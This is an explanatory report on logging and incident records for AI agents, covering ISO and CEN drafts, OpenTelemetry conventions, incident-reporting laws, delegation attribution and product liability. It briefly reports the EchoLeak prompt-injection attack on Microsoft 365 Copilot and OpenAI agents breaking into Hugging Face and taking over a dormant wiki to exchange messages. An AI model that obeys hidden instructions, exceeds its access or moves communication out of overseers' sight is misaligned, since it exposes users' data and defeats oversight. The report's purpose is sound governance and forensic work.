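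Neither draft fixes a data format. An annex to ISO/IEC 24970 contains an information model, which describes the pieces of information in a log and how they relate, but the annex is "informative", meaning that nobody has to follow it. ISO and IEC mention JSON and XML, two common formats for structured data, only as examples. VDE likewise concludes that the standard does not impose a fixed schema.

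The drafters explain this in their introduction, where they write that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". The standard also has to work for both a medical scanner and a refund agent. But two companies could both comply and still send an authority logs that no single program can read. OpenTelemetry set out to solve this problem for engineers, and the formal standards leave it unsolved.

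#### Where the standards stand in December 2026

Smith reports that ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in June 2026, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, also lists it at that stage. The final text could differ from the draft that VDE summarised.

The European companion is further behind. CEN sent it to its members for comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date, and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply in December 2027. Another delay of the same length would push publication well past that date.

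### How a standard gains legal effect

A European standard on AI is voluntary when CEN and CENELEC publish it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the Act. After that, authorities must presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. This is the "presumption of conformity" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. A standard written at the Commission's request to provide this presumption is called a harmonised standard.

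A company may ignore the standard and comply in its own way, but it then has to show that its method meets the Act, so most will presumably prefer the standard. Recording OpenTelemetry traces does not remove that burden, however detailed the traces are.

In 2026, CEN and CENELEC published the first standard written for the AI Act. It covers quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* lists logging among the areas that later standards will support.

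### How the two ways of making standards compare

| | OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | The formal logging standards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Several versions a year | About three years to a first edition |
| Cost of reading | Free | Drafts on sale from about €90 each |
| Who decides | Two maintainers, after open review | National standards bodies |
| Stability | Names can change in any release | Text stays the same until a formal revision |
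| Legal standing | None, unless a law or contract refers to them | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission cites them |

The difference in speed is easy to measure because the projects began at almost the same time. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the start of the European logging standard to 20 March 2024, and OpenTelemetry formed its generative AI group the following month. Since then OpenTelemetry has written conventions for agents, renamed some of the fields and moved everything to a new repository, while the European standard has reached the draft stage.

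The process is slow partly because so many people have to agree. CEN's members are the standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. An engineer at the Dublin shop could not vote herself and would have to persuade Ireland's standards body, whereas she could propose a field to OpenTelemetry directly.

EU officials have a clearer place in the formal process, since they attend the meetings of the committee that writes the AI standards, though they do not draft the text. The committee has still faced questions about openness. In a case before the European Ombudsman, the complainant had pressed the Commission on CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the diversity of the experts' backgrounds. National votes do not guarantee that consumers or workers are represented.

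#### Free access to standards with legal effect

OpenTelemetry's conventions are free to read. DIN sells the European logging draft from €90.50 and the international one from €105.20, according to its listings *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and *Artificial intelligence* (2025). These are small sums for a company, but a job applicant who wanted to know what the shop should have recorded would need to buy both.

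Two nonprofit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies that sell them. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-588/21 P that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in reading the law outweighed those commercial interests.

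Once the Commission has cited a logging standard, the ruling gives people a strong claim to see it for free. The case concerned requests to the Commission for documents. The ruling did not order standards bodies to stop selling their work or decide whether standards can be copyrighted. It also does not clearly cover drafts, which have no legal effect yet.

### What NIST has done on agent standards

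In the United States, NIST has so far favoured voluntary, industry-led standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on agent standards on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to support industry's work on standards, encourage open-source protocols, and fund research into agents' security and identity.

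NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned meetings from April about what prevents particular sectors from adopting AI. In *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises voluntary guidelines, as well as research into how agents can prove their identity to people and other agents.

NIST did not mention logs or telemetry in either description. Its work on identity could still help. OpenTelemetry's conventions have no standard field for who authorised an agent, and OpenTelemetry could add one if NIST produced an agreed way to express that. A voluntary guideline could also refer to unfinished conventions at little risk, since nobody would break the law because a name changed.

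### Ways for a law to use OpenTelemetry

Suppose the EU wanted every high-risk agent's log to include the name of the company that supplied its model. OpenTelemetry has a field for this, but renamed it from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37.

#### Cite a fixed version

The law could cite version 1.36 and require `gen_ai.system`. Companies would know exactly what to record, and an official's search program would not break when OpenTelemetry published an update. But a company that moved to newer software would start sending a different name, and would have to send both names or convert its records before handing them over. After a few years, the law might require a format that no current tool produces by default.

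A fixed version also leaves out everything added later. A law that adopted version 1.28 in 2024 would have required nothing about tools or agents. Fixing a version makes more sense for a format that has settled. The SEC, for example, made XBRL compulsory nine years after the format's first version appeared.

#### Cite whatever version is current

The law could instead refer to the latest version, as standards bodies do among themselves. In CEN's logging draft, a dated reference means that edition only, while an undated one means the latest edition, including any amendments. Referring to the latest version is tolerable when revisions take years and national bodies have to approve them.

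If the law had required the latest version of OpenTelemetry, the release of version 1.37 would have put every company that still sent `gen_ai.system` in breach, including some that were following OpenTelemetry's advice to leave existing defaults alone. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving companies a year to adopt each new version. Even so, two maintainers whom voters couldn't remove would be deciding what companies across the EU had to record. The maintainers would also face far more lobbying than they do now.

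#### Publish a fixed subset

A regulator could write a short list of required facts, with "the company that supplied the model" as one entry. A separate table would show which OpenTelemetry field holds each fact in each version. When OpenTelemetry renamed `gen_ai.system`, the regulator would have added one line to the table, and the legal duty would have stayed the same.

The EU has a legal basis for something like this. The European Commission's *Article 41* page describes its power to adopt "common specifications" in certain cases where suitable harmonised standards are missing. EU lawmakers may not favour this approach, though. In the 2026 amendment, they removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for providers' plans to monitor AI systems after sale, and instead asked it for guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use that guidance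 to suggest log fields.

The main risk is neglect, because somebody at the regulator has to follow OpenTelemetry's releases and understand them. A new name is easy to handle, but some changes also alter what a record means. For example, after version 1.41 split `invoke_agent` in two, an official who counted only one kind of span would miss some agents. The regulator's list could also fall behind as companies use agents in new ways.

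This still looks like the best option while the conventions are in development, because it specifies which facts the law requires and leaves engineers free to change their names. It would suit the short list of facts about each refund (amount, currency, recipient, authoriser and limit), and OpenTelemetry has no standard field for most of these anyway.

#### Have a formal body adopt the conventions

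ISO or CEN could take a version of OpenTelemetry's conventions through its own process and publish it as a standard. The Commission could then cite a European edition, and companies that used it would gain the presumption of conformity. SPDX, the Linux Foundation's format for listing a program's components, set a precedent when it became an ISO standard in 2021. The Linux Foundation is also the parent of the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry.

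The drawback is that a formal standard can fall behind the project it came from. The ISO standard for SPDX matched version 2.2.1, and the project released version 3.0 in 2024. A formal edition of the agent conventions could likewise require `gen_ai.system` long after engineers had stopped using it. ISO might also change the text during its own review, leaving two conflicting versions. It would also need a settled text to start from, and the agent conventions are still unfinished.

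#### Ask companies to declare their format

Lawmakers may not need to cite OpenTelemetry. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires a system's technical documentation to specify the data structures its logs use. A provider could meet that requirement by naming the version of OpenTelemetry it follows. An official could then look up that version's field names before searching the logs.

This declaration would work well with a regulator's short list of facts to record, because it would show where to find them. But it has to be accurate, and it has to cover every program in the trace, because the agents in one trace may follow different versions.

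## Whether traces can supply incident reports

Several laws now require companies to tell an authority when their AI causes serious harm. A company with good traces already has part of the information such a report needs. But traces contain little about harm, which is what creates the duty to report under most of these laws.

### Who has to report, and how fast

The EU AI Act's main reporting duty, in *Article 73*, requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. They must report as soon as they establish that their system caused the incident, or that a link is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. A provider that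 cannot finish the report in time may send an incomplete one first.

The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a form for incident reports. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. The kettle refund was unexpected behaviour, but a malfunction becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the harms listed in the Act.

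*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, although the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear how many incident reports it will produce before those requirements apply.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies behind the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how. A draft of the code, which Ezell and colleagues quote, asked for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and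 a root-cause analysis. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the code recognises that companies cannot gather all of this information afterwards, so they have to decide in advance what to record.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police (Mayer Brown, 2025).

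New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Developers must also report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

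| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, with shorter limits of 10 and 2 days |
| AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk to life |
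| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | State government | 72 hours |

None of these duties covers the kettle refund, because the shop does not develop models and its refund agent is not a high-risk system. Its agent for ranking job applicants is high-risk. If the shop bought that agent, the supplier has to report any serious incident, but the shop may hold the traces. The 15-day deadline can also start when the shop becomes aware of the incident, so the supplier may lose some of that time before it hears anything.

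### The OECD's broader definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a Common Reporting Framework for AI incidents and an AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from news articles. The EU wants its approach to align with both, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

The OECD's definition of an incident is broader than the EU's definition of a serious one. It includes any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health or rights, property, communities or the environment, or disrupts critical infrastructure. The kettle refund would count as harm to property. The OECD also defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If the payment company had blocked the £4,800 refund, the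 attempt would probably have been a hazard.

A company could therefore describe many more events in the OECD's terms than the AI Act requires it to report. But using shared terms would not change which events each law requires it to report.

### What an investigator needs to know

Ezell and colleagues divide causes into *system factors* (how developers built the agent), *contextual factors* (the circumstances it met) and *cognitive errors* (mistakes in handling the task). System factors include faults in the ordinary code around the model, and contextual factors include unclear instructions. The researchers use "cognitive" for faults visible in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

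One incident can have causes in all three groups. In the refund case, the number `4800` reached the payment agent without a unit, which is a contextual factor. If the agent's model then interpreted it as pounds, that is an error of understanding. If ordinary code did, that is a system factor, and the shop would need to fix a different part.

The researchers match each group of factors to the information that would help identify it. Prompts, outside material such as emails, and information about the tools help identify contextual factors. Records from the surrounding code, system documents and lists of recent changes help identify system factors. The model's replies, actions and written reasoning can help identify factors in all three groups.

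Under this proposal, an incident report would name the exact model and version, link to public documents, describe the agent's tools and include a redacted log. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs itself in case investigators asked for them, and would keep them longer for riskier work, such as making purchases.

#### What the public accounts of EchoLeak left out

The email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot exploited a flaw called EchoLeak. The instructions hidden in the email worked without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after the testers reported it.

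Ezell and colleagues tried to explain the incident from the public accounts. They could tell that the code around the model had failed to filter the email or stop the private data from leaving, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those two errors might need different fixes.

Investigators would want logs showing the email, the prompts at each stage, the agent's output and the model's reasoning. They would also want the documents and change records for Microsoft's defences, including the fix. An OpenTelemetry trace with content capture could have supplied the email, the prompts and the output, but not the history of the defences, because developers write those records outside any single request.

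#### What security specialists add

Pustozerova and colleagues list what an incident report should contain when an attacker has compromised an AI agent. The two lead authors drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, who did not necessarily endorse every part of the paper. The lead authors leave open which items should be compulsory.

They want a record of everything an agent reads from and writes to its memory, so that investigators can detect tampering. An attacker might plant a false instruction in the memory months before the agent acts on it. They also want the full chain of delegation and every message between agents.

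For tools and autonomy, an incident report needs to cover both what the design allowed and what happened. For instance, an agent might have access to twenty tools and use two. Its design might require a person to approve every large refund, but the agent might have paid one without asking.

They also warn that an incident can arise from the way components interact even when each works as its makers intended. The kettle refund may be an example. The refund agent always gave amounts in pence, and the payment agent may have been built to expect pounds. An investigator who tested either agent alone might find nothing wrong.

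### How the needs match OpenTelemetry's fields

The table compares the main items from the two studies with OpenTelemetry's conventions. "Covered" means that the conventions include the information by default, but a program can still leave it out if nobody has instrumented the step.

| What an investigator needs | Where OpenTelemetry records it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time and order of the steps | Start and end times, parent links | Covered |
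| Agent and its version | Agent's name, identifier and version | Covered |
| Model and its settings | Model that answered, temperature and other settings | Covered |
| Which agents took part | `invoke_agent` spans | Covered |
| Tools the agent used | `execute_tool` spans | Covered |
| Errors the programs noticed | `error.type` | Covered |
| Developer's instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Only with content capture |
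| Prompts and replies | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Only with content capture |
| What went into and came out of each tool | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Only with content capture |
| Tools the agent could have used | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Only with content capture |
| Messages between agents | Messages on the `invoke_agent` span | Only with content capture |
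| Memory reads and writes | Operations for agent memory, in development | Only with content capture |
| Model's private reasoning | No field | Missing |
| Autonomy, as designed and in practice | No field | Missing |
| Chain of delegation | No field | Missing |
| State of a tool before and after use | No field | Missing |
| System documents and change records | No field | Missing |

The entry for memory is the least certain. A span could show by default that an agent used its memory, but an investigator looking for tampering needs the text the agent read or wrote, and OpenTelemetry normally records that text only if the option is turned on.

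With the default settings, an investigator can learn which programs ran and in what order, but little about why they did what they did. Ezell and colleagues' contextual factors depend heavily on prompts and outside material, which traces record only when content capture is turned on.

OpenTelemetry could add fields for some of the missing items. For autonomy, one field could show whether a person approved a payment, and another could show what limit applied. But system documents describe the agent across all its requests, so it would make more sense for the incident report to link to them than for every trace to repeat them.

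### A report on the kettle refund

Suppose the shop decided to report the refund voluntarily. The form below lists items that an authority might reasonably request, filled in from the trace alone.

| Box on the form | Default settings | Content capture on |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Start and end of each step | Start and end of each step |
| Agents involved | Refund agent and payment agent | Refund agent and payment agent |
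| Model used | Refund agent's model only | Refund agent's model only |
| What the clerk requested | Empty | Refund of £48 |
| What the agent did | Used `issue_refund` without an error | Paid £4,800 |
| Chain of events | Six steps in order | Six steps, with `4800` becoming £4,800 between e5 and f6 |
| Cause | Empty | Mix-up of units in the payment agent, in either its model or its code |
| Who authorised the payment | Empty | Empty |
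| Harm | Empty | Empty |
| Corrective action | Empty | Empty |

Both versions of the report omit the payment agent's model because nobody instrumented that call. An authority that counted incidents by model would therefore assign this one to the refund agent's model, which might have had nothing to do with it.

The shop's staff would have to fill in the last three boxes. They might know that the clerk was allowed to order only a £48 refund. The accounts would show a loss of £4,752, less anything the customer sent back. For the corrective action, a developer might write that every amount is now recorded with its unit.

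A report under SB 53 would need far less. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Detailed traces would add nothing to such a report unless the authority asked for more. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and even the versions lawmakers see may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025).

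### Why the trigger is the hard part

Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. The kettle refund left no error in the trace, so an alert for failed steps would not have caught it. The shop might find out when it checks its accounts, or if the customer calls about it.

The problem is more serious when the harm happens outside the system that the trace records. Suppose an agent at a clinic doubles the dose on a prescription, and the patient becomes ill three days later. The trace records a successful database change, and the hospital records the illness. Article 73's 15-day reporting period begins when the provider or deployer learns of the incident, so it never begins if nobody connects the two records.

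A trace becomes much more useful once somebody suspects the agent. It could show that the agent changed the dose shortly before the pharmacist filled the prescription, which might establish the "reasonable likelihood" of a link that requires the provider to report.

#### Compromises without harm

An attacker can also take control of an agent without causing any of the harms listed in the Act, at least at first. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromise does not trigger Article 73 unless it causes harm. EchoLeak exposed a way to steal private data, but it would have been outside the reporting duty unless it had led to one of the listed harms. If an attacker works slowly, a company may delete the early logs before anyone recognises the attack.

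EU law sometimes requires companies to report a problem even if it has not caused harm. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers of digital products have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A company can check its own systems for an exploited vulnerability without knowing what happened to the people affected.

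The American laws mostly wait for harm to occur. Arnold and Llerena explain that SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm. One of these requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

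OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but this was hard to tell from the public accounts, and it was harder still to show that the risk of catastrophe had increased. They argue that a reporting law should produce such information, not require a company to have it before it must report.

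*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable in the EU, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the AI Office. It also filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* places the wiki incident in the spring, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay".

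#### Harm that builds up

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. They tried the criteria on ten documented incidents, then varied the details to see when the result would change. Of the original ten, five qualified for escalation, two qualified for an alert, and three were discarded. The cases show where reporting rules can go wrong, but they cannot show how often the criteria would fail, because there were only ten and the researchers chose them.

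One weakness is that laws tend to assess incidents one at a time. At the peak of one case, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. The researchers judged that the whole pattern was severe enough to escalate, but that a single image might not be. An agent that wrongly refused a £10 refund to each of 20,000 customers could likewise cost them £200,000 in total without any single refusal looking serious.

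The EU financial rules known as DORA require banks and other firms to add together technical incidents that share a root cause. DORA also uses measurable thresholds, such as an effect on more than 100,000 clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. Traces could help with both, because an engineer could use them to find every refund handled by the same version of an agent or to measure how long a fault lasted.

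Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance for harm that continues at a low level and reporting when the rate rises abnormally. The shop could do this by running a program to check its agent's refunds and recording the results in OpenTelemetry's evaluation event. If the program normally found two wrong refunds per 10,000 but found sixty per 10,000 one week, the shop would have reason to report before anyone had matched each error to a customer's loss.

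This would move the trigger from confirmed harm to something software can count, but the regulator would first have to define a wrong refund and set the tolerance. Agreement may be difficult for less tangible harms. Gomez and colleagues point out that OpenAI counts users with signs of possible mental health crises, while Anthropic counts conversations that could leave people disempowered, so nobody can simply add or compare their figures.

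### What common records would still improve

Supporters of a common format could still argue that good traces would help companies write the required reports faster. That is probably true, especially under the shorter deadlines. A company with 15 days might manage to join separate logs by hand, but one with two days or 72 hours would benefit much more from a trace that already puts the events in order. Article 73 also permits an incomplete first report, so a provider could send the times, versions and steps immediately and explain the cause later.

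A common format would help most when the provider and the deployer are different companies. The shop could send its trace to the supplier of the applicant-ranking agent, whose engineers could read it without learning the shop's own log format. But the trace would still be incomplete if the shop had not turned on content capture.

Common records would also make reports easier to compare. Public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, and their broad categories can hide important differences. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, yet both could be classified as the same kind of event. An authority with records of the steps before each accident could tell them apart. It could also find incidents at different companies that involved the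 same version of a model.

The comparison would work only for information that companies record in the same way. Two companies could use identical fields for a tool call and still describe the resulting harm differently. To address this, an authority might combine the categories of harm in the OECD's framework with OpenTelemetry's names for the technical steps.

More detailed reports also create risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately cause a reportable incident at a rival, hoping the report would reveal confidential information. An attacker who knew which fields a report used could also design an attack that left no sign in them. The researchers suggest replacing free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain several reports. That would protect the people and companies involved, but other shops would not learn from a category such as "wrong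 payment" that they should check whether their agents confuse pence with pounds.

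## Whether traces can show who is responsible

The kettle refund cost the shop £4,752, and somebody has to bear that loss. The parent links in the trace show that the refund agent called the payment agent, but not whose instructions the two agents were following. With one clerk and one refund, it is easy to guess who gave the instructions. When an agent works for several people at once, the records can be consistent with more than one of them having given the instructions.

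### Six events and two orders

Abhinav Mishra and Kumar Sharad prove this in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. Both work for Splunk, a part of Cisco that sells software for searching logs. They assume a delegation may last longer than any single trace.

In their example, an agent with two delegations under way produces six events. It uses Drive for files, Slack for chat and Confluence for internal documents.

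| Event | What the agent did | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A |
| 2 | Read a message in Slack | B |
| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B |
| 5 | Posted a message in Slack | B |
| 6 | Wrote to a file in Drive | A |

Mishra and Sharad suggest two ways of deciding which events belong to the first delegation. One takes everything in trace A, and the other takes everything in Drive. The example fails as printed because both rules select events 1, 3 and 6.

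Traces may not show which user asked an agent for which action. Suppose Anna and Ben each gave the agent a job, and the agent uses its own account for every tool, so the logs never name either of them. The agent read two Drive files, a Slack message and a Confluence page, then posted a summary to Slack and updated a third Drive file. Anna may have asked it to update the third file from the other two, while Ben wanted a Slack summary of the message and the Confluence page. Or Anna may have wanted a Slack summary of the first file and the message, while Ben wanted the third file updated from the second file and the Confluence page. If one program handles all the Drive work and another handles the rest, each with its own trace, the telemetry is the same in both cases.

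The general proof follows the same steps. If telemetry has at least two events and no field that reveals the delegation, the events can be divided between two delegations in more than one way. The telemetry is the same for every division, so nobody can tell from it which division is right. Six events can be divided between two delegations in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each delegation gets at least one.

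### Shared authority and shared cause

A trace groups events by what caused them, which may not match who authorized them. If the payment company had been offline when the clerk ordered the refund, the agent might have retried the next morning in a new trace, still acting on her order. If the shop paid its refunds in one overnight job, a single trace could contain payments that three clerks had ordered.

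Putting a session or task number on every event would not fix this. When several agents share a job, each may open its own session, and a retry may open another. A plain number also cannot show that the payment agent's authority came from the refund agent's. Mishra and Sharad therefore set four requirements:

- Every event carries a lasting identifier for the delegation it belongs to.
- The record keeps authority separate from cause, so a delegation can span several traces and a trace can contain several delegations.
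- Each delegation links to the one it came from, so an investigator can retrieve everything that any agent did under the clerk's order.
- All tools describe their actions and resources in the same terms, starting with four verbs: read, write, share and invoke.

They judge that OpenTelemetry partly meets the first and last of these and does not meet the other two. It can carry a delegation identifier but does not define one, and it has spans for tool calls but no stable set of verbs.

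An identifier would not be enough either without rules for issuing it. A faulty or hostile agent could label its payments with another clerk's order. If a payment had no identifier, it would be unclear whether nobody had delegated it or the software had failed to record the delegation. In Mishra and Sharad's design, a gateway between the agents and their tools issues each identifier, ties it to a person whose identity the gateway has checked, and marks any event without an identifier as "unbound".

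### How badly guesswork performs

Mishra and Sharad simulated a company with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to measure how well investigators could manage without a delegation field. They ran three kinds of job 3,000 times each: one where the agent read from several tools in parallel and then wrote up the result, one where several agents handed work to each other, and one with many retries.

They tried three methods of regrouping each delegation's events. One grouped events by trace. Another grouped events that happened close together, using whichever window of five seconds, 30 seconds or two minutes worked best. A combined method used traces, sessions, time windows, the user, the agent and the tool, much as security teams do now. The percentages below are the median share of a delegation's events that each method recovered, and the scores are the median "ambiguity", where 1 is best.

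| Job | By trace | By time | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 6%, score 1 | 100%, score 169 | 100%, score 1,543 |
| Several agents | 100%, score 1 | 100%, score 10,856 | 100%, score 107,718 |
| Many retries | 4%, score 1 | 100%, score 130 | 100%, score 1,107 |

Mishra and Sharad define ambiguity as the number of groupings that fit the telemetry. That number should not depend on the method, so the scores make more sense as a count of how many delegations a method mixes together. On that reading, grouping the parallel reads by trace finds 6% of a delegation's events and mixes in nobody else's. The combined method finds them all, but in a heap that mixes 1,543 delegations. (Their discussion credits some of the scores to the wrong methods, so the figures here follow their table of results.)

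The simulation shows how guesswork can fail, but not how often it fails in real companies, because the researchers chose how much the jobs overlapped and how often the traces broke. A typical delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces in the parallel job and 55 in the job with retries, so grouping by trace was bound to do badly. In the job with several agents, each delegation produced one connected trace, and grouping by trace usually worked. Ordinary traces might therefore work quite well for a shop that starts one trace for each order and passes the context to every program.

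The experiment does not really test the new design, because the gateway records the answer for every event that passes through it, so the design gets a perfect score on those events. The experiment does suggest that the extra field adds little overhead. In a smaller test with real tool calls, each event grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

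### What the proof leaves open

The proof follows almost directly from its premise. If a shop's receipts leave out the customer's name, nobody can work out the name from the receipts alone, and the remedy is to print it. Mishra and Sharad accept that OpenTelemetry could carry the identifier. Sharma and Shah propose a design that passes delegation identifiers between agents, gives each delegation an expiry date, and lets its owner revoke it. Engineers could supply both the missing field and an agreed set of rules for filling it in.

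A court may not need the field in every case. Civil courts usually decide on what is more likely than not, so a judge could reject most of the 62 divisions as absurd. The answer may be obvious if only one clerk was on shift, or if the word "kettle" appears in the captured text. The missing field matters most when a busy agent handles many similar orders with content capture turned off.

Even a perfect delegation record would leave much of the kettle dispute unsettled. Mishra and Sharad require the record to include the time, identifiers for the event and the delegation, the person, the agent, the tool and the action, but not the amount or the limit. The £4,800 payment would appear under the delegation of a clerk who had ordered £48, with nothing to show that it exceeded her order. The researchers intend their design to attribute actions even when the person did not mean them to happen, such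 as when a malicious email caused them, and they leave the law to decide who should pay.

### Disclosure under the EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software. It applies to products that go on the market or first come into use after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products.

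In the case of the clinic whose agent doubled the dose on a prescription, the patient could claim against the company that made the agent without proving that it was careless. She would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. A clinic that built the agent for its own use would count as the manufacturer. If the defect lay in a component, such as a model from another firm, that firm could also be liable.

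If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. She therefore doesn't need a trace showing which company's agent changed the dose, though the companies will need one if they argue over their shares. The manufacturer also couldn't pay her less on the grounds that an attacker had helped cause the harm, for instance by planting instructions in an email.

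She may still need the trace to show that there was a defect. Under the directive, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, such as the developer's instructions to the agent. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which should cost less if the traces use published field names.

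The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging as a breach of such rules. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and a complete trace may be its best evidence.

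#### Records the patient might not reach

The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the clinic bought the agent, the supplier is the defendant, but the clinic may hold the traces. The directive does not make a business liable merely for using a product, so the patient might have to obtain the clinic's records by other legal means, such as a negligence claim or a national rule on evidence from third parties.

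The trace may also be gone by the time she sues. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years after if the injury was slow to appear. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months.

### Which law covers the kettle refund

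The directive would not help the shop, which is a company that has lost money. It compensates people, not companies, and only for losses that result from injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The European Union leaves claims like the shop's to national law, including contract law.

The shop would probably start by asking the customer to return the excess. Irish and English courts generally let someone who has overpaid by mistake recover the money. For that claim, the order for £48 and the bank's record of £4,800 would matter far more than the trace.

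If the customer could not repay the money, the shop might turn to the supplier of the payment agent, most likely under their contract. If content capture was on, the trace would show that the refund agent sent `4800` without a unit and that the payment agent paid £4,800. The supplier could reply that its instructions required amounts in pounds, in which case the shop's agent would be at fault. To decide which agent was at fault, a judge would need the contract and the instructions as well as the trace.

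The two companies could avoid much of this argument by agreeing in advance. Their contract could require a unit with every amount and specify who bears the loss if the unit is missing. It could also require both sides to keep the text of every payment instruction and exchange it if there is a dispute.

### When US companies have to keep their logs

In the United States, a company has to preserve relevant data once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it fails to take reasonable steps to do so and the lost data can't be restored or replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge may not tell a jury to presume that the data was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against the company, unless the company meant to keep the data from its opponent.

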